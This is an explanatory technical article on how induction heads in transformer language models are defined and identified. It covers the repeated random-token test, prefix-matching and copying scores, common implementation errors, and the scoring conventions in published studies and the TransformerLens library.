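# Prefix-matching and copying scores: how induction heads are identified in large language models

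## What an induction head is, and the two ways of defining it

An induction head is a component inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token comes next. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head looks back to that B and makes the model more likely to predict B next. Researchers write the pattern as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. The name is an analogy with inductive reasoning, which would infer that what followed A last time will probably follow it again.

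*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) reported finding induction heads in models small enough to analyze almost completely. Three months later, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) looked for them in models of up to 13 billion parameters, which required a different definition. The two definitions share a name, so evidence that a head meets one is easily mistaken for evidence that it meets the other.

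### Where a head looks and what it writes

A transformer turns each token into a vector, its embedding. It then carries one running vector per token position, the residual stream, through all its layers. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its output back in. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities for the next token. Promoting a token means raising its logit.

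Most transformers alternate two kinds of layer. MLP layers (small feed-forward networks) work on each position separately. Attention layers move information from earlier positions to later ones, and each consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Leaving aside normalisation and bias terms, the vector that one head adds to the stream at position $i$ is

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j\right)$$

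Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, and $A_{ij}$ is the share of the head's attention at position $i$ that goes to position $j$. These shares add up to 1 for each $i$. The four $W$ matrices are the head's learned weights.

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that an attention head's computation separates cleanly into two parts. The QK circuit, $W_Q^\top W_K$, appears only in the attention shares. It compares a "query" vector made from the current position with a "key" vector made from each candidate position, which determines where the head attends. The OV circuit, $W_O W_V$, appears only in the output and determines what the head writes once it attends to a token. A head can attend to the right token but write nothing useful, or copy whatever it attends to but attend to the wrong token, so any test for induction heads has to check both circuits.

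### From one "Mr" to the next

Both Anthropic papers use the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book as their running example. Suppose the text contains "Mr Dursley" and "Mr" appears again later. (Real tokenizers split "Dursley" into several tokens, but treating it as one doesn't affect the explanation here.) The simplest version of the mechanism uses two heads in different layers.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it, and copies across what it finds. At the position of "Dursley" it adds a vector that amounts to "the token before this one was Mr". Every other position gets a mark of the same kind.
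2. At the second "Mr", the induction head in the next layer makes its query from the current token, "Mr". It makes its keys from the marks that the previous-token head left behind. The query matches the key at "Dursley", because the mark there is "Mr".
3. The head attends to "Dursley". Its OV circuit reads the identity of that token and writes a vector at the second "Mr" that raises the logit of "Dursley".

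An induction head attends to "Dursley" almost entirely because of the token that comes before it, but the head's output depends on "Dursley" itself.

Elhage and colleagues call the link between the two heads K-composition, since the first head's output goes into the second head's keys. The algebra is short. Write $t_j$ for the token at position $j$ (a vector with a single 1 in it) and $W_E$ for the embedding matrix. After the first layer, the stream at position $j$ holds the token's own embedding, $W_E t_j$, plus the previous-token head's contribution, $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} W_E t_{j-1}$. Put that into the induction head's attention score and one of the resulting terms is

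$$t_i^\top M\, t_{j-1}, \qquad M = W_E^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E$$

$M$ has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry is the amount added to the attention score for one pairing of the current token with the token before the attended one. An induction head needs large entries on the diagonal, where these two tokens are the same. Suppose a match adds 8 to one position's score while a hundred others stay at 0. Softmax then gives the matching position $e^8/(e^8+100)$, or about 97% of the attention.

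Elhage and colleagues observed that when the current token has not occurred before, their induction heads attend to the start token, a special token at the beginning of the input, and do nothing.

None of this depends on what A and B are. One-layer models also contain heads that copy earlier tokens, but those heads attend to words that could plausibly come next, based on the training data. Such a head might copy an earlier "Dursley" after "Mr" because surnames usually follow titles. An induction head would copy the second token of a pair even if the two were never adjacent in the training data, as long as they were adjacent once earlier in the prompt.

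### Why one layer is not enough

In the first layer, the residual stream at each position contains only the embedding of the token there, and sometimes the token's position in the sequence. A first-layer head at the second "Mr" can compare "Mr" with "Dursley", but the stream at "Dursley" doesn't yet include the information that "Mr" came before it. An earlier component has to add that information before an induction head can use it.

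Olsson and colleagues tested this reasoning by changing the architecture so that each head could blend the key at every position with the key from the position before, in a proportion learned during training. This "smeared key" makes a previous-token head unnecessary. Ordinary one-layer models predict tokens late in a long text only slightly better than early ones. With smeared keys, one-layer models developed a larger improvement on late tokens, and deeper models developed it earlier in training than usual.

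*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer one that can do the task. This is slightly weaker than proving that one layer can never do it. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) shows that two layers are enough by giving an explicit construction with a single head in each layer and no MLPs. The first layer stores each token together with its predecessor and the second does the matching, the same division of labour that Elhage and colleagues found in trained models.

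### Other ways to the same behaviour

The pair of heads described above is the minimal circuit, but trained models often use a more elaborate one. After publishing, Elhage and colleagues found a bug that affected one of their diagrams. The corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads in their two-layer model also used the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens, so they could match on more than just the previous token.

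In a comment published alongside Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how well the simple account describes heads in two-layer models that have attention but no MLPs. He replaced a head's attention pattern with an idealised one and checked how much of the prediction quality lost by deleting the head was recovered. For the previous-token head, attending to exactly the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending only to exact [A][B] … [A] matches and to the first token recovered about 65%. Allowing for two-token matches, [A][B][C] … [A][B] → [C], added another 10 points. These patterns therefore missed roughly a quarter of what the induction head's attention contributes, even in about the easiest setting for the simple account.

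Olsson and colleagues report evidence that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, uses a different mechanism for induction. GPT-2 adds a positional embedding, which encodes the token's position, to the residual stream at each position. At the second "Mr", an earlier head attends to the first "Mr" and copies its positional embedding to the current position. The induction head builds its query from that embedding, shifts it forward by one position, and so attends to the token just after the first "Mr". This mechanism doesn't use a previous-token head. It is called Q-composition because the earlier head feeds the induction head's query instead of its keys. It works only in models that put positions into the residual stream. Rotary attention, a popular alternative, applies position inside the attention calculation instead, so models with rotary attention can't use this mechanism.

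Another variant occurs in masked diffusion models, which fill in blanked-out tokens anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. The current token is a blank, so the induction head can't match on it. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) describes how first-layer heads in small models of this type bring in a neighbouring token both at the blank and at the position to copy from. Composition therefore happens on both the query side and the key side, but the induction head's function is recognisably the same.

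### A circuit or a behaviour

The first definition is mechanistic. Elhage and colleagues defined an induction head as part of a particular circuit in small attention-only models, and they checked for it in the weights. The head's QK circuit, combined with the previous-token head, should match identical tokens, and its OV circuit should copy. They tested both properties using the eigenvalues of the relevant matrices, and every head they had identified scored at the extreme on both. The definition was still imprecise. In their follow-up, Olsson and colleagues conceded that the earlier paper had applied the name to heads with a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together.

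The second definition is behavioural. Olsson and colleagues call a head an induction head if it does two things on a sequence of random tokens followed by a repeat of itself:

- **Prefix matching.** The head attends back to the token that induction would pick as the next one, meaning the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current token. (The published wording has the attended token "followed by" the current one, which is a slip for "preceded by".)
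- **Copying.** The head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

This definition doesn't require a previous-token head, K-composition or any other particular mechanism, so the GPT-2 heads that locate tokens by position qualify just as well as the heads in the two-layer model.

Olsson and colleagues switched to a behavioural definition for practical reasons. They wanted to know whether induction heads drive in-context learning, a model's use of its prompt to predict better, in models of every size. But a circuit is far harder to read from the weights when there are MLP layers between the heads, because an MLP is non-linear and the matrix products above no longer describe everything that reaches a head. They wrote that they could not reverse-engineer induction heads in models with MLP layers. They also wanted to score heads at many points during training across 34 models, the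 largest of which had 1,600 heads (40 layers of 40). A behavioural test only requires running the model on suitable input and recording what each head does.

The drawback is that passing the test does not show which mechanism a head uses. Suppose a head halfway up that 40-layer model attends to the right token on repeated random text and promotes it. About twenty attention layers and as many MLP layers have already written to the residual stream it reads from, and any of them may have supplied the information it matches on. The two-head circuit would explain the result, but so would a circuit that matches longer prefixes or one that nobody has described.

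Some evidence connects the two definitions. In small attention-only models, where both kinds of measurement are possible, Olsson and colleagues found that their behavioural scores correlate well with measures taken from the weights. For large models, the connection is an extrapolation. Elhage and colleagues announced in 2021 that induction heads in large models also rely on K-composition with a previous-token head, but the 2022 sequel did not demonstrate this. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the evidence from large models as primarily behavioural.

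Anthropic's researchers have since found what looks like a more elaborate version of the two-head circuit in a production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) noted that it was unclear how induction heads carry out induction. They gave the model a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". To trace how the model arrives at "Sally", they used features, which are directions in the residual stream that represent recognisable properties. One set of heads marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt, much as a previous-token head would. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and produced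 generic aunt names.

When the name was "Aunt Mary Sue", the textbook mechanism of literal matching (the current token is "Mary", so look for the token that came after "Mary") and the match on aunts and uncles contributed independently. However, these results come from single prompts, and Kamath and colleagues chose the heads for the part they played in each prompt, not for their scores on random tokens. The results therefore don't establish how a given high-scoring head works.

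In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined heads on ordinary text in the same model and found that the added complexity was in how the heads matched. Induction heads in early layers often copied literally, while heads in the middle layers matched on features such as the sound at the end of a line of verse. In the verse example they analyzed, the OV circuit still copied the attended token, just as it would in a literal induction head.

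The behavioural definition also has no natural cutoff. Olsson and colleagues note that real heads do not show the two properties perfectly and that their measurements form a continuum, although a clear subset of heads scores far above chance. Three heads that they singled out as induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model had prefix-matching scores of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.94. On their activation-based copying score, which they compute from the head's output as the model runs, the same three heads scored 0.89, 0.20 and 0.69. Whether the second head copies enough to count as an induction head depends on where the threshold is set.

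## The test input: sequences of random tokens, repeated

To run the behavioural test, a researcher picks a few dozen tokens at random and writes the sequence twice. With four ordinary words, the input might be "lamp river seven gold lamp river seven gold". In the first copy, the model has no basis for predicting the next token. From the second "lamp" onwards, induction predicts each next token correctly. At the second "river", for example, an induction head should attend to the first "seven".

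### Why the tokens are random

In ordinary text, a simple copying head that predicts "Dursley" after "Mr" because it is a plausible surname can look just like an induction head. Olsson and colleagues used random tokens to rule such heads out. In a random sequence, "river" is no more plausible than "gold" after "lamp", so plausibility doesn't help such a head predict the right token. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Li, Benna and colleagues, 2024) likewise uses prompts unlike the training data to avoid confounds from normal word statistics.

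In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Tom Lieberum used natural text instead of random tokens. He gave several public models the first paragraph of Harry Potter twice. In one head of GPT-2 XL, virtually every token in the second copy attended to the token that had followed it in the first. A pattern this regular is unlikely to arise only because the head attends to plausible continuations. But at any one token, such as "Mr", the head could be attending to a token either because it followed "Mr" in the first copy or because it is a plausible continuation.

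Repeated random input also makes it easy to compare a head's attention with and without an earlier match. Li and colleagues looked at the head with the highest prefix-matching score in GPT-2 small. It attended mostly to the start token during the first copy, where there was nothing to match, then mostly to the token after the current token's first occurrence during the second copy. On a plot of attention between every pair of positions, the second-copy pattern appears as a diagonal line called the "induction stripe".

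A random sequence can still contain a meaningful pair by accident, such as "blue" followed by "sky". Averaging a head's score over several random sequences reduces the effect of such pairs. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach on a larger scale, averaging over 5,000 random orderings in a related experiment on how models recall lists of common words.

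### What the artificial input costs

The drawback is that this input is unlike the text the model normally processes. According to a tutorial for Penzai, a software library for inspecting neural networks, Google's Gemma model tends to get confused by token IDs picked uniformly at random. Such sequences lack grammar and meaning, so if a head matches on either, its behaviour on them may be a poor guide to what it does on ordinary text.

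The repetition is also unnatural, because it is exact and long. At the second "lamp", only one token matches the earlier text. At the second "river", two consecutive tokens match, and the match grows by one with each token after that. In a 50-token sequence, only the first token of the second copy tests the bare [A][B] … [A] rule. By the tenth, a head can match on ten tokens.

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) measures the effect of match length in a 7-billion-parameter model reading prose. Across all heads, a token following a two-token match received more than twice the attention of one following a single-token match, and a token following a three-token match received still more. Classic induction attention made up less than 2% of the total. A head could therefore score highly on repeated random tokens but respond much less to the short matches that are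 usual in prose.

### The published recipes

Olsson and colleagues repeated 25 random tokens four times. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, kept the four copies but used 50 tokens and averaged over five sequences. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) also uses 50 tokens, four copies and five sequences. Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*, adapted this input to a model that handles speech as well as text.

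TransformerLens, a popular library for studying language models, uses two copies of a 50-token sequence. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) adopted that convention in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* to track when induction heads appear during training. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) used the same format to check that the heads it links to sycophancy are not simply induction heads. Fedorchenko and Alumäe (2026) also used it, in *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models*, to find the induction heads in a speech recogniser that come from its language model. Bajaj and colleagues used a much longer sequence of 1,000 common tokens, also in two copies.

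| Study | Tokens per copy | Copies | Token pool | Start token | Sequences averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | 25 | 4 | Vocabulary without the most and least common tokens | Yes | 10 |
| Crosbie and Shutova | 50 | 4 | Vocabulary without the most and least common 4% | — | 5 |
| Pouw and colleagues | 50, all different | 4 | Same exclusions; text, speech or both | — | 25 |
| Aoyama and colleagues | 50, or half the context if shorter | 2 | — | — | — |
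| *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* | 50 | 2 | Middle of the vocabulary | Yes | 30 |
| Fedorchenko and Alumäe | 50 | 2 | Whole vocabulary | Yes | 40 |
| Li and colleagues | 100, all different | 2 | The 100 most common English tokens | Yes | — |
| Bajaj and colleagues | 1,000 | 2 | Commonly used tokens | — | — |

A dash means that the study's description of the test leaves the detail out.

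### Length

A longer sequence gives more positions to average over, which makes the score less noisy. It also adds more tokens that can draw attention away from the matching one, because softmax divides a fixed amount of attention among all the tokens so far and gives a little even to those that don't match.

In the earlier example, a match adds 8 to the head's attention score. Halfway through the second copy of a 50-token sequence, the target shares attention with about 75 other tokens and gets $e^8/(e^8+75)$, or 98% of it. At the same point in a 1,000-token sequence, the target shares attention with about 1,500 other tokens and gets 67%. The head's score falls by almost a third even though its weights are the same.

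By this reasoning, the 1,000-token recipe should give relatively low scores, but Bajaj and colleagues report an average of 0.34 across the heads of Llama-3.1-8B. Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B, a closely related model, reached 0.3. Sequence length can't explain a difference in that direction, so the two measurements must differ in some other way.

When each sequence is two copies of a fixed-length block, the token an induction head should attend to is always the same distance back, which is 49 tokens for a 50-token block. A head that always attended 49 tokens back would get a perfect score without matching anything. Varying the block length between sequences would distinguish it from a head that does match tokens.

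Some models' contexts are too short for the standard length. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with contexts as short as four tokens, so they capped each copy at half the context. For example, a model with a 64-token context gets two copies of 32 tokens.

### Number of copies

Four copies of a 50-token sequence provide 150 positions at which a head can attend to an earlier copy, compared with 50 for two copies. But in the fourth copy, every token has occurred at least three times before, and the token after each of those occurrences is a correct target. If a head spreads 0.9 of its attention evenly across three targets, each gets 0.3, so the score depends on whether a study adds or averages these shares. Two copies avoid this problem because each position normally has one correct target.

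### Which tokens to draw

Even with two copies, a position can have more than one correct target if a token happens to occur twice in the original sequence. If a researcher draws $T$ tokens independently from a vocabulary of $V$, there are $T(T-1)/2$ pairs of positions, and each pair holds the same token with probability $1/V$. The expected number of accidental repeats is therefore

$$\frac{T(T-1)}{2V}$$

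A random sequence of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 contains on average about 0.02 pairs of identical tokens, which is negligible. With a vocabulary of 500, the average rises to about 2.5 pairs. Some models have vocabularies that small, such as those that turn speech into a few hundred discrete units.

Suppose a head divides its attention equally among all earlier matches, and "lamp" occurs twice in the original sequence. At the first "lamp" in the second copy, there are two earlier matches, so the target that the test counts gets half the attention. At the next "lamp", there are three, so the target gets a third. Averaged over 50 positions, 2.5 such pairs reduce an otherwise perfect score to about 0.94. The score would fall less for a head that matches longer stretches, since the tokens before each "lamp" usually differ.

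Longer random sequences contain more accidental repeats. A sequence of 1,000 tokens drawn independently from a vocabulary of 50,000 would contain about 10 accidental pairs of identical tokens. The simplest way to avoid these is to draw tokens without replacement. Pouw and colleagues required all 50 tokens to be different, and Li and colleagues shuffled a list of 100 different tokens.

The choice of pool also affects how normal the input is. Very common tokens are familiar to the model but have strong associations with one another. Very rare ones have few associations, but the model may have seen them so seldom in training that it represents them poorly. Excluding the most common 4% and the rarest 4% is a compromise that still leaves 46,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

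Vocabularies also contain special tokens, such as end-of-document markers. One of these in the middle of a sequence could make the model treat the rest as a new text. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* avoids this by drawing tokens only from the middle of the vocabulary. Fedorchenko and Alumäe drew uniformly from the whole vocabulary, so their sequences had a small chance of including a special token.

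### The start token

An induction head that finds no match tends to attend to the start token, as the GPT-2 small head did throughout the first copy. Without that token, its attention has to go elsewhere.

Olsson and colleagues included a start token when they measured prefix matching, but they note in a footnote that they mistakenly omitted it from their copying test. They write that without the token, some heads that did prefix matching on real data would get anomalously low scores on the test sequences. They don't explain why in the footnote. The first random token may replace the start token as the default target of attention and draw attention away from the matches. Or a model trained on texts that always begin with a start token may behave oddly throughout a text that lacks one.

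It is easy to leave out the start token by mistake, because many tokenizers add it automatically when they convert text, but a researcher who draws random token IDs bypasses the tokenizer and has to add it by hand. Several published descriptions don't mention a start token, so it is unclear whether the input had one. This is a reason to rerun the test with a start token before concluding that a low-scoring head doesn't do prefix matching.

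### The cost on a large model

One run of the model yields the attention patterns of all its heads, so the test is cheap in computing time. Memory can be a problem, because each head's pattern has an entry for every pair of positions. With a start token, both the 25-token recipe in four copies and the 50-token recipe in two come to 101 tokens. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads. At 2 bytes per entry, storing all their patterns takes

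$$1{,}024 \times 101^2 \times 2 \approx 21 \text{ million bytes},$$

or 21 MB. Two copies of 1,000 tokens with a start token come to 2,001 tokens, and the same calculation gives 8.2 GB. The input is about 20 times as long, but the patterns take up almost 400 times as much memory.

Most of this storage is unnecessary. A program can work through the model one layer at a time, holding about 256 MB of patterns for the longer input. With two copies, the score uses only one entry for each position in the second copy, so the program can save those entries and discard the rest. For all 1,024 heads, these take up about 2 MB. The program needs a version of attention that exposes the pattern, which the fastest implementations never write out in full.

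Ablation takes far more computation than the prefix-matching test, since it needs a separate run for every head removed. Olsson and colleagues evaluated each ablation on 10,000 examples of 512 tokens. Ablating 1,024 heads this way would require processing more than 5 billion tokens. Their prefix-matching test needs only 10 sequences of 101 tokens, or 1,010 in total. They scored heads in all their models but ran ablations only on the small ones.

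### Text, speech and a mixture of the two

Pouw and colleagues tested whether the kind of token affects which heads stand out in SpiritLM, a version of Llama-2-7B trained further on a mixture of text and speech, with the speech represented as discrete tokens. They ran the repeated random-token test with 50 text tokens, with 50 speech tokens, and with 25 of each in random order. High scores were distributed similarly across the heads in all three cases, although their strength varied. The original Llama-2-7B generally scored higher than SpiritLM. They suggest that the extra training on speech may have weakened induction, but say that this needs checking.

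Pouw and colleagues also report a sharper division between text and speech, measured on task prompts rather than random sequences. Of the 50 highest-scoring heads for each, 25 were not among the top 50 for the other. Each prompt gave two examples of a written sentence followed by its spoken version, then a new sentence for the model to speak. Whenever a token had occurred before, they recorded how much attention each head paid to the token after the earlier occurrence. They averaged the results separately for text and speech over 120 prompts.

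The other 25 heads were on both lists. Two lists of 50 picked at random from 1,024 heads would share only two or three, so the overlap is substantial even on the task prompts. In those prompts, text and speech also differ in how their tokens repeat. A text token is a word or part of one, while a speech token covers 25 milliseconds of sound, and slower speech contains relatively more repeated tokens. Some heads may look specific to speech because they respond to this repetition. The random test removes the difference by repeating 50 different tokens four times in both modalities.

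Pouw and colleagues found similar distributions of scores on the random sequences and the task prompts, which is some evidence that heads identified with the artificial input also do prefix matching on meaningful input. The top 50 heads may still differ between the two, because small changes in score can move heads across the cutoff.

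## The prefix-matching score

The prefix-matching score is the average share of attention that a head gives, on repeated random tokens, to the token that induction would predict next. It measures only where the head attends, so a separate copying score is needed to test whether the head then promotes that token.

### The formula

Take two copies of a sequence of $T$ random tokens and number the positions 1 to $2T$, with the start token, if there is one, at position 0. The token at position $i$ in the second copy first occurred at position $i-T$. The token after that first occurrence is therefore at $i-T+1$, which is the same as $i-(T-1)$. Aoyama and colleagues write the score as

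$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=T+1}^{2T} A_{i,\;i-(T-1)}$$

where $A_{ij}$ is again the share of the head's attention at position $i$ that goes to position $j$. The sum leaves out the first copy, where there is nothing to match. A head that always puts all its attention on the right token scores 1, and one that never attends to it scores 0.

Suppose the sequence is A B C D A B C D, so $T$ is 4. The table gives invented attention shares for the four positions in the second copy, with the targets in bold.

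| From | Start | A (1) | B (2) | C (3) | D (4) | A (5) | B (6) | C (7) | D (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (5) | 0.20 | 0.05 | **0.60** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | | | |
| B (6) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | **0.75** | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | | |
| C (7) | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | **0.80** | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | |
| D (8) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | **0.73** | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

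Each row adds up to 1, and the blank cells are later tokens that the head can't see. The score is the average of the bold entries:

$$\frac{0.60+0.75+0.80+0.73}{4} = 0.72$$

The target in the last row is the second A, even though it is in the second copy, because it comes right after the first D. Induction therefore predicts A after the second D. The target is three positions back in every row, which produces the induction stripe.

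### One position off

Other kinds of head produce stripes of their own, and some of these lie right next to the induction stripe. For the second B in the example, at position 6, the relevant positions are:

| Position attended to | Token | Kind of head | Average in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $i-1$ | A (5) | Previous-token head | 0.035 |
| $i-(T-1)$ | C (3) | Induction head | 0.72 |
| $i-T$ | B (2) | Duplicate-token head, which attends to earlier copies of the current token | 0.04 |
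| $i-(T+1)$ | A (1) | No standard name | 0.065 |

A program that uses $T$ where it should use $T-1$ will rank duplicate-token heads at the top. This mistake is hard to notice if the model has such heads, because a few heads still score high and many score low. Using $T+1$ would make most induction heads seem absent.

The error noted earlier in the published definition is of this second kind. Olsson and colleagues originally wrote that the head attends to earlier tokens that were "preceded by the current token", which was correct because in [A][B] … [A] the token before B is A. In September 2022 they recorded this wording as an error and changed it to "followed by". In their methods text, they likewise describe averaging attention to the tokens that "preceded the same token in earlier repeats". Taken literally, the revised definition and the methods text both describe the token before the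 earlier A, at $i-(T+1)$.

The measurement was almost certainly right. Later in the same definition, the head is described as attending to the token that induction would suggest comes next. Tom Lieberum's comment on the paper restates the criterion without the slip, with the head attending to the earlier B when the model reaches the second A. The results also fit the correct position, since one of the heads that Olsson and colleagues scored, at 0.75, visibly continues repeated phrases by attending to the words that followed them before. A head with three quarters of its attention two positions too early could hardly do that. Anyone who implements the test from the written description should still check it by hand on a short sequence.

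Averaging a whole diagonal of the attention matrix, instead of only the rows in the second copy, can cause a smaller error. With a start token, the diagonal $T-1$ positions back has $T+2$ entries, two of which come from rows in the first copy. One of these two is attention to the start token, where an idle induction head puts nearly all its attention. For $T=50$, a head that attends only to the start token would score $1/52$, or about 0.02, instead of 0. In the four-token example, two of the six entries would be wrongly included.

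### More than two copies

Each extra copy adds another valid target for every token, so four copies contain $T(1+2+3)=6T$ target entries. But only $3T$ positions attend to them, and each has a total of 1 to give. Even a perfect head can average no more than

$$\frac{3T}{6T}=0.5$$

per entry. With $R$ copies, the maximum is $2/R$.

Adding up the attention to all valid targets at each position, and only then averaging over positions, restores the maximum to 1. A third option is to count only the most recent target, as the two-copy formula does. These choices give different scores for the same perfect head on four copies, and the third also depends on which targets the head prefers:

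| Where the head puts its attention | Average per entry | Sum per position | Most recent target only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the most recent target | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Evenly across all targets | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| All on the earliest target | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

Olsson and colleagues used four copies and described their score as the average of all the relevant attention entries. A literal average could not exceed 0.5, but all three heads that they singled out in their largest model scored higher, and one reached 0.94, so they must have normalised differently. They most likely summed the attention to all the targets at each position, since their description refers to all earlier repeats, but this is an inference from the numbers. Counting only the most recent target would also allow 0.94.

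With four copies, the summed score is always twice the per-entry score, so a cutoff of 0.3 requires 60% of a head's attention under the per-entry version and 30% under the summed one. The most-recent score can't be converted to either, because it depends on how the head divides its attention among the targets.

That choice can change as a sequence goes on. Saanum (2025) studied induction heads on input where tokens recur in different contexts, and found that most attended more to the continuation from the matching context. One head spread its attention evenly across contexts for the first three repetitions, then shifted it to the matching one. A summed score that counted all the continuations as valid wouldn't show such a change.

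*HeadVis*, by Luger and colleagues, takes the same average on ordinary text, over all pairs of tokens where the attended token came just after an earlier occurrence of the current one. They call the result the induction score. Multiple targets are a bigger problem here. If "the" has occurred 20 times before, it has 20 targets, and no head can average more than 0.05 across them. The score therefore depends on how often words recur in the text, so it isn't comparable with a score from random tokens. It also requires the tokens themselves to match, so, as Luger and colleagues note, it doesn't track heads that match on meaning or sound.

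### The TransformerLens head detector

The TransformerLens library includes a function that scores heads automatically, and its default score is normalised differently again. According to the source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/head_detector.py* (2026), the function first builds a target matrix $D$, with a 1 wherever an induction head should attend and a 0 everywhere else. It finds the targets by comparing the tokens and moving each match forward by one position, which gives the correct position for any number of copies and for accidental repeats.

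The function then compares $D$ with the head's attention in one of two ways. The default, called "mul", is the fraction of all the head's attention that falls on the targets:

$$\text{mul} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}D_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}}$$

The denominator includes attention from tokens in the first copy, which have no targets to attend to. Two copies of 50 tokens with a start token have 101 rows of attention, each adding up to 1, and only 50 of them contain a target. A perfect induction head therefore scores 50/101, or about 0.5.

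The alternative, "abs", adds up the absolute differences between $A$ and $D$ in each row, averages the sums and subtracts the result from 1. The TransformerLens documentation page *transformer_lens.head_detector module* labels "mul" as legacy code, although it remains the default. Both measures have an option to ignore attention to the start token.

The next table applies the code's formulas to two hypothetical heads. Both attend to the start token during the first copy. After that, the perfect head attends only to valid targets, while the weak head moves only 5% of its attention to the target in the second copy.

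| Head and input | Prefix-matching score (summed) | mul | mul, ignoring start | abs | abs, ignoring start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, 2 × 50 tokens | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Perfect, 4 × 25 tokens | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Weak, 2 × 50 tokens | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1.00 | −0.45 | 0.53 |

Ignoring the start token fixes the ceiling of "mul" but creates a worse problem. It removes 95% of the weak head's attention from the calculation and leaves only attention to the target, so the weak head ties with the perfect one. The "abs" measure fails with four copies because a row of $D$ can contain up to three 1s, while a row of attention sums to only 1. No head can match a row with more than one 1, and the perfect head scores 0.

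The function also drops some settings without warning. If a user names a head type and supplies a list of texts instead of a single one, it scores each text with the default settings, ignoring the user's choice of measure and any request to leave out the start token. Computing the two-copy formula directly from the attention patterns is a safer way to get a score comparable with published ones.

### What counts as chance

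A head that spreads its attention evenly over every token so far gives each one $1/i$ at position $i$. Its score on two copies is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=T+1}^{2T}\frac{1}{i} \approx \frac{\ln 2}{T}$$

which is about 0.014 for 50 tokens. Adding a start token barely changes this. For four copies of 25 tokens, with the targets summed, uniform attention scores about 0.031. Part of the difference comes from the extra targets, so a score of 0.03 is twice the uniform level on one recipe and exactly at it on the other.

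Uniform attention is a lenient baseline, especially for short sequences, because real heads usually concentrate on a few tokens and may hit the target by chance. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with contexts of 4, 8 and 16 tokens, some of which had seemingly high scores that didn't improve with training. To see what chance alone could produce, they simulated heads that divide their attention at random, with every possible division equally likely. A score had to exceed 0.72, 0.35 and 0.16 respectively to be significant at the 1% level. With a context of 4 tokens, uniform attention would average only 0.29, so a head could score twice that and still fall short of significance. They concluded that induction heads had not formed in any of these models.

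In longer sequences, the score averages over more positions, so a high score by luck is much less likely. But a large model has many heads to test. If all 1,024 heads of Llama-3-8B attended at random, about 10 would still pass a test at the 1% level. Passing shows only that a head attends to the target more than luck would explain. A score of 0.1 on 50-token copies is far above chance, but the head still puts 90% of its attention on other tokens.

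### Attention is not the amount moved

A head's output depends on its attention weights and on the value vector it computes at each position, $v_j = W_V x_j$. If the value vector at some position is close to zero, that position contributes almost nothing to the output, even when it receives most of the head's attention.

This is common at the start token and other resting positions, where Elhage and colleagues noted that the value vectors are small. They therefore plotted value-weighted attention, which multiplies each attention share by the length of the value vector:

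$$A_{ij}\,\lVert v_j \rVert$$

They described this as showing how big a vector the head moves from each position, and credited Kobayashi and colleagues with recently introducing the same approach. They used such plots to show their two-layer model's induction heads processing a random sequence repeated three times.

Suppose that at the second "river" in "lamp river seven gold lamp river seven gold", a head puts 0.6 of its attention on the start token, 0.3 on "seven" and 0.1 on other tokens, whose value vectors have lengths of 0.1, 2 and 1 respectively. Multiplying attention by length gives 0.06, 0.60 and 0.10, so "seven" accounts for 79% of the total. The prefix-matching score for this position is only 0.3, although most of what the head moves comes from the right token. The score can also overstate how much a head moves from the right tokens, if it attends strongly to them but their value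 vectors are tiny.

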